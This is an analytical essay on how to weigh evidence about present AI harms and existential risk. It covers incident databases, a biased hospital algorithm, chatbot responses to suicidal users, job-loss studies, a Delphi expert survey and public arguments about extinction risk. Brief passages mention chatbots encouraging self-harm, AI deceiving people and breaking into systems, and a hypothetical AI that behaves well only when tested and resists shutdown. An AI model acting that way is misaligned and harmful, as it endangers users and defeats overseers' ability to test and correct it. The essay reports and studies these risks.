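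The share of incidents that gets recorded also differs greatly between countries, companies and kinds of harm. In a third database, AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents come from the United States and only 6.5% from Britain, the next highest country, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The AI Incident Database includes only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, almost all of them from English-language reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that one prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports about an incident, so the number of reports doesn't measure public interest. A company with many recorded incidents may be careless, or it may just be large and well covered by the English-speaking press.

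Slow harms hardly appear in the incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the databases define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A child's dependence on a chatbot grows gradually, so there is no single event for a journalist to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems as harms that its data probably undercount. None of its records contains a child's own account.

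Other totals are too high. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw records rose nearly tenfold, but four cases over two years are too few to show a trend.

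AI companies have much better data about their own systems than outsiders do, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incident reports that a company keeps private. Researchers therefore need different methods for different harms, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

### Discrimination in automated decisions

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is several years old but is still one of the clearest demonstrations of present harm, because its researchers had access that outsiders rarely get. They examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and they had both the program's scores and the medical records of almost 50,000 patients at one hospital.

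A computer program scored how ill patients were by predicting how much their care would cost, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is strong evidence of a causal link because the researchers found the design choice that produced the gap. But the comparison is with a better program, not with doctors choosing patients unaided, who might have been more or less fair. It is also hard to know how far the result applies to other software.

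More recently, in a 2026 article that Mengesha and colleagues cite, the American Civil Liberties Union counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition. The count covers known cases, so the true number is at least that high. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many searches the police ran. A wrongful arrest is a grave harm to the person arrested whatever the rate is, but a city deciding whether to ban the software would need to know whether it causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents, since eyewitnesses also identify the wrong people.

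### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2025 covers crimes committed with and without AI. The figure comes from victims' complaints, so it leaves out people who were too embarrassed to complain or never realised someone had cheated them. It can't show how much money criminals would have stolen without AI.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure whether two kinds of AI fraud were becoming more harmful per attempt. They concluded that the data on deepfake scams were too limited to tell. For voice-clone fraud, in which a caller imitates someone the victim trusts, they could only compare the harm with the population that might receive such calls, which they consider a weak substitute for the number of people criminals target. Because criminals don't report their failed attempts, losses could be rising either because the fakes are more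 convincing or because criminals are making more calls, and these two problems have different remedies.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to study. The harm is the making and sharing of the image, so the software's causal role is seldom in doubt. Deepfakes are also common enough for an ordinary survey to detect. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. One in 17 said they had been victims, and one in eight knew a victim personally.

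One in 17 is about 70 respondents, so even with a random sample the true figure could be more than a percentage point higher or lower. Self-reports add errors in both directions, because some victims never learn that an image exists and some respondents may be describing crude edits made without AI. The survey is still a much better guide to how common the harm is than a count of news stories.

### Chatbots and self-harm

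Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, sometimes in thousands of messages. It is very difficult to establish what would have happened without the chatbot, because someone who discusses suicide with one may already be in danger.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated something easier to define, the number of conversations in which an American sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. Their estimate was about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

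The estimate combines three kinds of published figures. The first is the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This number comes from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI sites and the share of its users who are American. The second is OpenAI's report that around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The third comes from OpenAI's own tests, which suggested that its default model gave a bad response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

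| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots became much less likely to respond badly in any one conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds because many more people were using them. After allowing for error, the team estimated a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the data don't settle the matter.

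The yearly totals are less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging, so applying the results to every conversation about suicide probably makes the totals too high. The totals also depend on other chatbots having the same users and faults as ChatGPT, which is doubtful for the companion characters popular with teenagers. The 4 million are bad responses, not injuries or deaths. Without a chatbot, some of the people who received them might have called a helpline, and others might have talked to nobody.

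### Job loss

An incident database can't record a job that an employer decided not to advertise, so economists compare groups of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

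The researchers allowed for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, but they could not assign AI to some firms and withhold it from others. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and junior programmers might have suffered most from those cuts even without AI. The 13% is a gap between groups of workers, not the share of their jobs that AI eliminated.

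*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Both studies could be right, because an average over workers of all ages can hide losses among the youngest, and Danish and American employers behave differently. Both also cover the first years of chatbots, when AI was much weaker than what employers can buy now, so they are poor evidence about whether AI is destroying jobs in late 2026.

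### The Delphi study of 272 experts

None of this evidence measures discrimination, fraud and job loss on the same scale as more extreme dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to do so with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

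The study covered 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections ("business as usual") and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations").

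The earlier result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, comes from the first scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

The threshold for these figures, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any of the ten. A global loss of privacy would therefore count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, but much of the gap between the two sets of estimates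 probably comes from the threshold.

The following table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals for the first scenario.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
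| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts gave dangerous capabilities an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and false information, which is already a familiar harm, 3.44. But they thought dangerous capabilities were about 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

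The gap between familiar and extreme dangers shrinks further with pragmatic mitigations, to an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment and 12% from dangerous capabilities. This may be because the experts expected job losses and concentrated wealth to persist. In their comments, they attributed both to the way economies work, which a safety team at an AI company can do little to change.

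Even so, a catastrophe from inequality may be very different from one caused by a weapon. The top level of the scale is worldwide systemic oppression for discrimination and at least a million deaths for physical harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that a permanent dictatorship might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million. The 21.5% and the 11% are therefore chances of different outcomes.

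The 18 figures also can't be added together, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them into one figure. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But if the same few events accounted for most of the risk in every category, the overall chance might be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%.

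The study has other limitations. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and in other research such specialists have given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters have. People may also worry most about the field they chose to work in. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The study did not define "pragmatic mitigation", so each expert may have imagined a different set of laws.

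The order changed when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, the category closest to the chatbot cases, ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity. This may be because people outside a field notice different dangers, or because the severity scale didn't measure part of what worried the experts.

### Current AI as an existential risk factor

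A harm that could not end civilisation by itself might still make that outcome more likely. Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push the countries involved to build or use weapons of mass destruction.

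In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI is plausibly a risk factor for existential catastrophe through its effects on power and information. Their argument does not assume that anyone will build AGI.

AI can shift power between countries, companies and citizens. If governments see AI as a race, they may spend less on other dangers, become more likely to fight, and tolerate weaker safety precautions from developers, including those who might one day build AGI. Governments can also use AI to watch their citizens, and a worldwide repressive regime that nobody could ever remove would itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Large technology companies can resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news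 outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

Companies choose what people see online using systems designed to hold attention. These systems tend to favour posts that make people angry, and organised campaigns can exploit this. Deepfakes make false stories more convincing and also let guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. A public that can't agree on basic facts will find it harder to deal with a pandemic or climate change.

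A simple calculation shows how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic severe enough to end civilisation if nobody contains it, and a 10% chance that containment fails. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If falsehoods spread by AI raise the chance of failure to 15%, the risk rises to 0.15%, so AI has made the catastrophe 50% more likely even though it played no part in creating the virus.

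Present harms can affect both terms in the formula that combines arrival dates with danger. If the pandemic comes before AGI, the extra 0.05 points belong in *b*, the risk from less advanced AI. An arms race that led to carelessly built AGI would raise *r* instead.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how large any of these effects are. They also set aside AI's benefits, such as helping to detect cyberattacks or respond to other dangers. They make a good case that causal paths exist, but someone who thinks AI will do more to prevent pandemics than to worsen them could accept every path and still conclude that current AI lowers existential risk.

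### Decisive and accumulative risk

In most stories about AI and extinction, humanity loses at a particular moment, when a superintelligence takes control and nothing people do afterwards makes any difference. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A healthier society might have survived that shock.

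Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly describe AI worsening other dangers, such as a virus or a nuclear stand-off. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, the harms from AI also worsen each other. For example, fraud might make people distrust official messages, which would make the next cyberattack harder to manage. Kasirzadeh selects manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights as harms that could build up in this way, and doesn't claim that every social harm could.

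One objection is that civilisations have collapsed many times without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local problem can become global. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread everywhere, but a weaker argument that the collapse would be permanent. The same connections let unharmed regions send food, engineers and medicine to damaged ones, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

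Critics also say that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that researchers should build simulations and look for early warning signs. But the hypothesis doesn't yet specify how much damage is too much, so nobody can say how close society is to the threshold. It would gain support if recovery from similar shocks, such as power cuts or market crashes, took longer and longer as AI use spread, and lose support if recovery times stayed the same or got shorter.

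For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do to spot dangers to the whole banking system.

### One path to collapse, link by link

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. In it, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere and few people trust what they read. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The table divides the rest of the scenario into links and gives the evidence for each.

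| Link | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyberattacks easier | In 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that AI had largely run, and in 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during tests | Observed |
| An attack blacks out three continents at once | The failure of one power station can spread through a grid, but nobody has carried out an attack on this scale | Partly observed |
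| The blackouts crash the world economy | A small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, but not yet a worldwide collapse | Partly observed |
| Deepfakes and distrust obstruct the recovery | False claims spread widely during COVID-19, but AI's share of the damage is unknown | Partly observed |
| Local conflicts grow into large wars | Wars have spread in this way before, but not because of accumulated harms from AI | Not observed |
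| Civilisation never recovers | Earlier collapses did not end humanity's prospects | Not observed |

The evidence gets weaker along the path, and there is none for the last link, which would make the catastrophe existential. Even at the observed link, AI helps defenders find intrusions as well as helping attackers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say it is disputed which side gains more, though they see persuasive reasons to think attackers do.

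The whole path can still matter even if its links are weak. To use invented numbers, if each of the six links had a 50% chance of occurring once the earlier ones had, the whole path would have a 1.6% chance. If years of smaller harms raised each chance to 70%, the total would be about 12%, more than seven times as high. Accumulative risk is distinctive because moderate damage in several places can multiply the danger, even if no single harm looks threatening.

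As with Carlsmith's chain of premises, other paths could lead to collapse, and they would add to the total risk. But people can intervene at every link, for example by installing grid controls that work without the internet. A government that doubts the scenario's ending might still want those controls, because a long blackout would kill people even if civilisation recovered completely.

### How firms and regulators respond to known faults

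Present harms are poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. The biased hospital program only predicted costs, and its bias doesn't suggest that general intelligence is near. Recorded incidents can also rise because more people use AI, even if the systems become no more capable.

Present harms are better evidence about danger, because the conditional risk *r* depends partly on how quickly people notice a fault and correct it. By OpenAI's own tests, the share of bad responses in difficult conversations about suicide fell from about 60% to 8% within a few months in 2025. This large improvement is encouraging, and OpenAI made it without waiting for a new scientific theory. But the faulty model had already been in use for more than a year, and by then many millions of people were talking to it every week. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers,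 including suicides, so at least part of the legal response came well after the harm.

Regulators often don't learn about such faults from official reports. As Mengesha and colleagues describe, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models, but its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms most people would call serious. The reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents.

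Investors don't necessarily learn more from company disclosures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US financial regulator. Its sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. When a listed company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not revealed the cost.

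The experts in the Delphi study thought that AI developers and governments bear the most responsibility for reducing the risks, while users and the public are the most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues argue that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act, because a company that slows down to make its product safer bears all of the disadvantages but receives only a small part of the benefit. A company deciding whether to release a much more dangerous system would face the same incentive.

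Even a good record of fixing current faults would be a limited guide to how people would handle an AI that can hide its faults. OpenAI could measure its chatbot's bad responses, change the model and test it again. A fault would be much harder to find in an AI that behaved well whenever it detected a test. If that AI could also resist being switched off, a delay of a year might be too long.

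## Arguments that answer one question with evidence about another

How quickly a company fixes a faulty chatbot is some evidence of how it would handle a more dangerous system, because the same people and incentives would be involved. Without that premise, this argument from present harm to future danger would fail. Many public arguments about AI leave out the premise that would connect their evidence to their conclusion. Readers can often supply one, but the repaired argument usually supports a more modest conclusion.

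### Etzioni's survey of 2016

The clearest example is Oren Etzioni's article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that leading researchers did not share Bostrom's fears.

That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent 193 of its fellows a single anonymous question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies:

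- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He took this to mean that they saw no threat, but nobody had asked them about one. Two fellows who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have ticked the same box even if one thought it would kill everyone and the other thought it would cure every disease.

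Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and considered superintelligence a serious danger. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had misread Russell's answer and probably many others. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also wrote that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom himself thought expert surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

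Dafoe and Russell also pointed to a survey that did ask about danger. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had sent questions to four groups of experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and 170 of 549 people replied. One question told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These were the average answers:

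| Outcome | Most-cited AI researchers | AGI conference participants | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% | 24% | 18% |

Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined. Only 29 of the 100 invited from that group replied. The 18% for all groups is less useful, because over 40% of the replies came from participants in AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. Some sceptics also refused to take part, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too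 few to show whether the sample was skewed. They say they wanted to find out what experts thought, not to produce well-founded predictions.

So the survey is weak evidence about danger, and Etzioni's provides none. The two surveys agree fairly well on timing. The most-cited researchers' median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni sent out his question, and superintelligence would come later.

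Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should assess AI risk with data. He did not answer the objection that his data were about a different question.

He did have a separate argument about danger. The Marginal Revolution blog post *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system could be very clever and still do nothing until somebody asks. This is the right kind of argument because it would lower the conditional risk whenever advanced AI arrives. It is weaker now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and anyone who wants to revive it would need to show that very capable AI can stay useful without much autonomy.

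### Not soon, so not dangerous

A late arrival date lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe when it comes. That conclusion also depends on people having enough warning and using the time to make AI safe.

Etzioni later supplied part of this premise. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises a piece in which he names signs that AGI is approaching, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. Waiting for such signs is reasonable if they reliably come long before AGI and safety research takes less time than that. Neither condition looks secure, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities and nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

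Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did. He thought the necessary research would take several decades, and they wanted it to begin early for that reason, as with climate change. He accepted that the problem might be easier than it looked, or that governments might cooperate to solve it, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

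The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known argument for waiting. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might die of pollution there hundreds of years from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". This is an argument about priority, and it could be correct even if superintelligence were certain to be deadly, as long as nobody could do anything useful about the danger yet.

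Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied in 2019 that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Similarly, if making AI safe takes 30 years and superintelligence is 50 years away, work has to start within 20 years. If there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is only 25 years away, there is a 10% chance that starting today is too late. Russell also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies were spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

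The asteroid example is a good but incomplete reply to Ng. Engineers know roughly what they would have to do to an asteroid, whereas in the mid-2010s safety researchers did not know what kind of AI they would have to control. In a 2016 survey discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, many AI researchers took a middle view. They accepted the argument that AI could be dangerous but rated work on the problem as less valuable than other AI research.

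Ng's premise has since become much less plausible. Researchers can now experiment on systems that plan, deceive and break into computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the studies described earlier, so useful work is possible even if superintelligence is a century away. Someone could still argue that other work would be *more* useful, but they would have to compare the two kinds of work, not just show that superintelligence is far off.

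### Progress is fast, so danger is high

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The BBC wrote that he believes this because AI is "advancing so quickly", in a 2026 report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also connected the pace of AI progress to its risks, in a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He didn't give a probability of extinction, but thought that at the current "frankly terrifying" pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

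Speed alone doesn't make a technology dangerous. Chess programs went from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in a few decades without endangering anyone. An argument from fast progress to danger also needs the premise that safety research, law and other defences will fall behind as AI improves. Hubinger came close to stating this premise when he wrote in the same post that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one.

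Fast progress can also raise the risk of catastrophe by a given date without making AI any more dangerous when it arrives. Suppose superintelligence, if built, has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, and new test results raise the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 30% to 60%. The ten-year risk of catastrophe doubles from 6% to 12%, although nobody has learned anything about how superintelligence would behave. Someone who hears only the 6% and 12% figures might think researchers had discovered a new danger.

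With the premise added, the argument is serious, and the experts on the LEAP panel made it when they forecast a higher risk under rapid progress. Testing it requires knowing how fast both capabilities and alignment are advancing. METR has a good measure for capabilities, and estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, but nobody has a comparable figure for alignment.

### No AGI, so no grave danger

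In 2016, Etzioni told GeekWire that concerns about existential risk from AI had no foundation, because AI systems had only ever done very narrow tasks. Self-driving cars, he said, were not going to band together and take over the White House. Other people dismiss the risk because they doubt that AGI is coming. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* observes that AGI is hard to define and can seem very distant, so many doubters stop listening to warnings of catastrophe.

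The argument depends on the premise that only general AI can do grave harm, which is probably false. A malicious biologist would need a model to be very good at biology, but not at unrelated tasks. The same is true of large cyberattacks. Because AI is already far better at some things than others, Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly said in September 2026 that a system doesn't have to match humans at everything to be dangerous.

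In the formula for combining dates and danger, this mistake amounts to setting *b*, the risk from less advanced AI, to zero.

A narrower version of the argument works better. Transformer accepts that some dangers, such as losing control of AI, do depend on AGI. Someone who is confident that AGI won't arrive before 2050 can therefore be fairly confident that AI won't take over before then, even though ARCHES considers extinction without human-level AI conceivable. That person should still worry about engineered viruses, and researchers can test whether AI helps novices make them without agreeing on what AGI is.

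### Harm is real now, so future harm is fantasy

People seldom state this inference outright, and more often put the two claims side by side and let the reader connect them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says in his subtitle that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, calls superintelligence "a phantom" and then turns to job losses. Both give other reasons for doubting the danger. Marcus thinks nobody has explained convincingly how AI would kill everyone, and Ng argued that almost all of AI's value at the time came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. But a reader who remembers only the contrast may think present harms are themselves a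 reason to dismiss future ones.

Present harms from AI are not evidence against existential risk, because both can be real. A city with many traffic deaths can also be in an earthquake zone. Present harms may even be evidence for existential risk, if the argument that current AI is a risk factor for later catastrophes is right. Russell heard a related argument against existential risk from AI researchers, who said that no machine will ever kill millions of people because none ever has. The same reasoning would have ruled out nuclear weapons in 1944.

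Some present harms are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice because it can't tell good sources from bad ones, the harm comes from a limit in its abilities, which is a small reason to expect AGI later. A deepfake that fools a company's staff is harmful because the AI works well, so it is no reason to expect a delay.

The strongest version of the argument is about the quality of the evidence. Researchers can count the victims of sexual deepfakes, but they have to infer the danger of superintelligence from arguments and from weaker systems. A government with little money might reasonably deal first with the harm it can measure, even if the danger from superintelligence is real. Whether warnings of extinction take attention away from present harms is a separate question, which evidence can help to answer.

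### Companies gain from the warnings, so the warnings are false

A company that says its product could destroy the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by the myth that its founders are geniuses. Ng made a related accusation in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), saying that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the problem of lost jobs.

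Suppose Ball is right about the motive, and companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real. Then the warnings are not evidence for or against the danger, and a listener who put the risk at 5% before hearing them should still put it at 5%. To show that the warnings are false, a critic would need evidence about AI itself.

The history also makes it hard to treat the warnings as a sales technique. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving machines the wrong purpose, and Alan Turing had raised similar worries earlier. Neither had an AI company to promote. One of the people who spoke out in September 2026 had just resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do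 so once Anthropic sold its shares to the public, which is a fair question because he could make that promise without giving anything up.

Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, because sincere people can be wrong. Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. If so, its leaders are mistaken rather than dishonest, and showing that they are mistaken requires an argument about how AI works, not about who profits. People who already feared AI may also have been more likely to join a company known for its safety research, in which case their agreement is partly a result of who applied.

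Marcus's version is more careful. He thinks at least some people in these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but he objects to the effects of saying so. He argues that ten years of such talk have brought billions from investors to OpenAI and Anthropic and concentrated power in a few dangerous hands. This could be true even if the warnings are correct, so it is a reason to be careful about how to warn people but not to disbelieve the warnings.

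A company's financial interest is a good reason to discount what it says without evidence and to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. This applies to its reassurances too, because companies also gain when governments believe their products are safe and impose fewer rules.

### The loss would be vast, so it is likely

It is easy to infer that extinction is likely from how bad it would be, though hardly anyone defends this inference openly. A vivid description of extinction makes it feel more probable, and a speaker who dwells on what humanity would lose may seem to have shown that the loss is coming. The size of a disaster is not evidence of its likelihood, so no extra premise can fix the argument.

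The size of the loss does matter for deciding what to do. Homeowners buy fire insurance without thinking a fire is likely. Müller and Bostrom end their paper with a similar argument. They say they know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop or that superintelligence would be good for humanity, so people should study the risks. That conclusion doesn't require a high probability of harm. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average, not counting future generations.

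This argument requires the premise that some available action would reduce the chance by that much at a reasonable cost. Without that premise, anyone could justify any expense by describing a large enough disaster.

People make the same mistake in reverse when they treat AI's benefits as evidence that it is safe. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's use in preventing medical errors and car accidents, and Mark Zuckerberg said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. Russell asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He adds that accidents such as Chernobyl kept the nuclear industry from delivering many of its benefits, so people who want the benefits of AI have a reason to care about its risks.

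### The dispute of September 2026

Most of these inferences appeared within a few days of each other in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

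Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people believed and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. He considers the risk from current models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist who had answered Etzioni's survey ten years earlier, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

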